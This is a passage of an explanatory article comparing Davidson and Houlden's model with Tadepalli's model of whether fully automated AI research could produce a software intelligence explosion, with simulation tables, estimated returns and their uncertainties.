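|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10-fold | 70-fold | 460-fold |
| 2 | 1,000-fold | 300,000-fold | 100 million-fold |
| 3.6 | 20,000-fold | 90 million-fold | 400 billion-fold |

A nearer ceiling shortens the acceleration in every row. Even a distant ceiling allows little acceleration when r starts just above 1, because r soon falls below 1.

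With median values, the acceleration is short and mild. Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI software has recently doubled every three months, counting any improvement as a doubling if it is as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. An eightfold jump in pace would cut the doubling time to about 11 days. If r stayed at 1.2, each doubling would then take about 3% less time than the last, and software would in theory become infinitely good after 11 months. But r falls in their model, and after the initial jump the pace rises by less than half before it starts to drop.

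Davidson and Houlden allowed for uncertainty by running many simulations with values drawn at random from their ranges. The table shows how often AI progress reached a given amount in a short time.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year of progress here includes the usual gains from both better software and more computation. Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributes half, so software alone has to advance by six years' worth to count as three years of overall progress. Ten years of progress in one year requires a software ceiling more than 10 orders of magnitude away and returns that stay high until software gets close to it. Davidson and Houlden expect 30 years of progress in one year only if researchers discover a radically different kind of AI or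 if the ceiling is about 30 orders of magnitude away.

The results barely change when the model includes the time needed to train each new generation of AI, and they are broadly similar when automation happens gradually. But every version depends on the same guesses about r and the ceiling, and Davidson and Houlden tell readers not to trust more than one significant figure.

### Why cheaper AI labour is not enough

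Davidson and Houlden start from full automation, while Tadepalli assumes that people must always do some of the research. In his model, lasting acceleration therefore requires both more AI labour from the same chips (efficiency) and a shrinking share of tasks that only people can do (capability).

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5 and research effort without AI is 1, his formula becomes:

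research effort = 1 / [(1 − h)²/X + h²]

Here h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and X is the amount of AI labour relative to the human workforce. Total effort can't exceed 1 + X, the combined supply of human and AI labour.

| AI labour (X) | People must do 50% of tasks | 10% of tasks | 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 93 | 926 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 100 | 9,100 |

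If people have to do half of the tasks, raising AI labour from 10 to 100,000 increases research effort only from 3.6 to 4, because the tasks people do still limit progress. If AI labour stays at 10, reducing the human share from 10% to 1% does not increase research effort, because the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

Tadepalli therefore calculates two returns. The efficiency return is the number of times AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The capability return is the number of times the limit that human-only tasks place on research doubles for each doubling of that effort. This limit is 4 in the second column of the table, 100 in the third and 10,000 in the fourth. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

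### Two returns and 49% of simulations

Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 as a continuous rate) by that of research staff (about 2.4-fold, or 0.86). This gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software rather than computation. He then estimates how working time is divided between short and long tasks. By his estimate, each doubling lets AI systems take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.

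The estimated capability return is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Each doubling of research effort would raise the limit set by human-only tasks about 11-fold, but would make AI labour only 2.1 times as plentiful. The efficiency return is lower than the capability return in 80% of his simulations, so he considers efficiency the more likely obstacle to an explosion.

The capability return is less certain than it looks. Tadepalli estimated how common long tasks are from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. When he includes tasks of more than one hour, the estimate changes enough that the return would fall to about 1.4. The return would also be about 1.4 if tasks could not substitute for each other at all (σ = 0). Both changes together would put it well below 1. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, and AI systems may take over messier research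 more slowly.

Both returns are above 1 in 49% of the simulations. This is the share of random draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and mostly describes past AI development. He warns that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The efficiency return is above 1 in 56% of the draws and the capability return in 85%, so a study of only one of them would make an explosion look more likely than his model does.

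The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The other five inputs together account for 24%, and the rest comes from how the inputs combine. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Leaving out the lowest of the four published rates that Tadepalli averages would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.26.

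The model includes the compute the company uses to run AI researchers but not the compute it uses for experiments, so a shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion even in draws where both returns are above 1. Counting past growth in experimental compute as research effort would also lower the efficiency return to 0.8.

### Do human records apply to superhuman researchers?

Neither study has data on researchers more capable than humans. An AI system that had read and understood the whole research literature might see connections that no person could and easily find ideas that people had missed for decades. If so, the progress made by adding human researchers would be a poor guide to what it could do.

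Davidson and Houlden try to include this by converting ability into an equivalent number of AI researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is as useful as about 1.7 doublings in the number of researchers, while studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. They use 2 at every level of ability. This probably overstates what literal copies could add, since a billionth copy would have little to do, but it could understate the value of a researcher with much better ideas. The two errors may partly cancel, but there is no evidence from above the human range of ability to check this.

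Tadepalli's model counts better work on a task only as a gain in efficiency, so he says it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which is central to some other forecasts.

The objection is a good reason to doubt any upper limit based on human records, but it doesn't show that the returns would be high. A brilliant researcher would still have to wait for experiments, and finding the remaining improvements sooner would also bring software to its ceiling sooner.

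### When would returns fall?

Davidson and Houlden assume that each gain is harder than the last and that r itself also falls as software improves. They argue that most fields have lower returns than software research, so software may gradually come to resemble them. Tadepalli keeps both returns constant however far AI progresses, so an explosion in his model never ends.

The record from older fields doesn't settle which is closer to the truth over the next few orders of magnitude. Returns to chip research were high over four decades, but algorithms for linear programming improved much more slowly after 2001 than before, for unclear reasons.

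Davidson and Houlden say that assuming a steady decline in r could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If r stayed at 1.2 until software was close to the ceiling, progress would keep accelerating until then. If the easiest gains ran out first and r dropped quickly, progress might not accelerate at all after the initial jump. Some of those gains may already be getting used up, since AI assistance has probably sped up research well before full automation.

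### Would a brief acceleration matter?

Tadepalli counts only lasting acceleration. In 37% of his simulations, the capability return is above 1 but the efficiency return is not. In some of these, progress could still speed up for a time as AI systems took over tasks that had been waiting for people to do them, before AI labour became the limit.

A large jump in the pace of progress could matter even if progress started to slow immediately afterwards. Suppose full automation makes software progress eight times as fast, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, but r is only 0.8 and stays there. Software would still double about 19 times in the first year, compared with four times at the recent pace. By their conversion, that is nearly two and a half years of overall AI progress. At the end of that year, software would be improving about three times as fast as before automation.

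Three years of recent progress took AI roughly from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden point out that the acceleration would start from systems that already match human experts in AI research, so even a few years' worth of progress could produce systems well beyond human ability in many fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could then bring a century of technological progress in a few years, leaving governments to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another.

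Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* accepts that AI systems could plausibly improve very quickly once they do all AI research. It questions whether a large supply of extremely capable AI workers would then produce radical new technologies within a couple of years, because something other than a shortage of capable workers may be holding those technologies back. If so, a brief burst of AI progress would change AI much faster than the rest of the economy.

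Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to prevent a lasting acceleration could limit efficiency progress. Lowering the efficiency return by about 6% from his central estimate would bring it to 1 and rule out an explosion in his model, but it would do little to reduce the initial jump.
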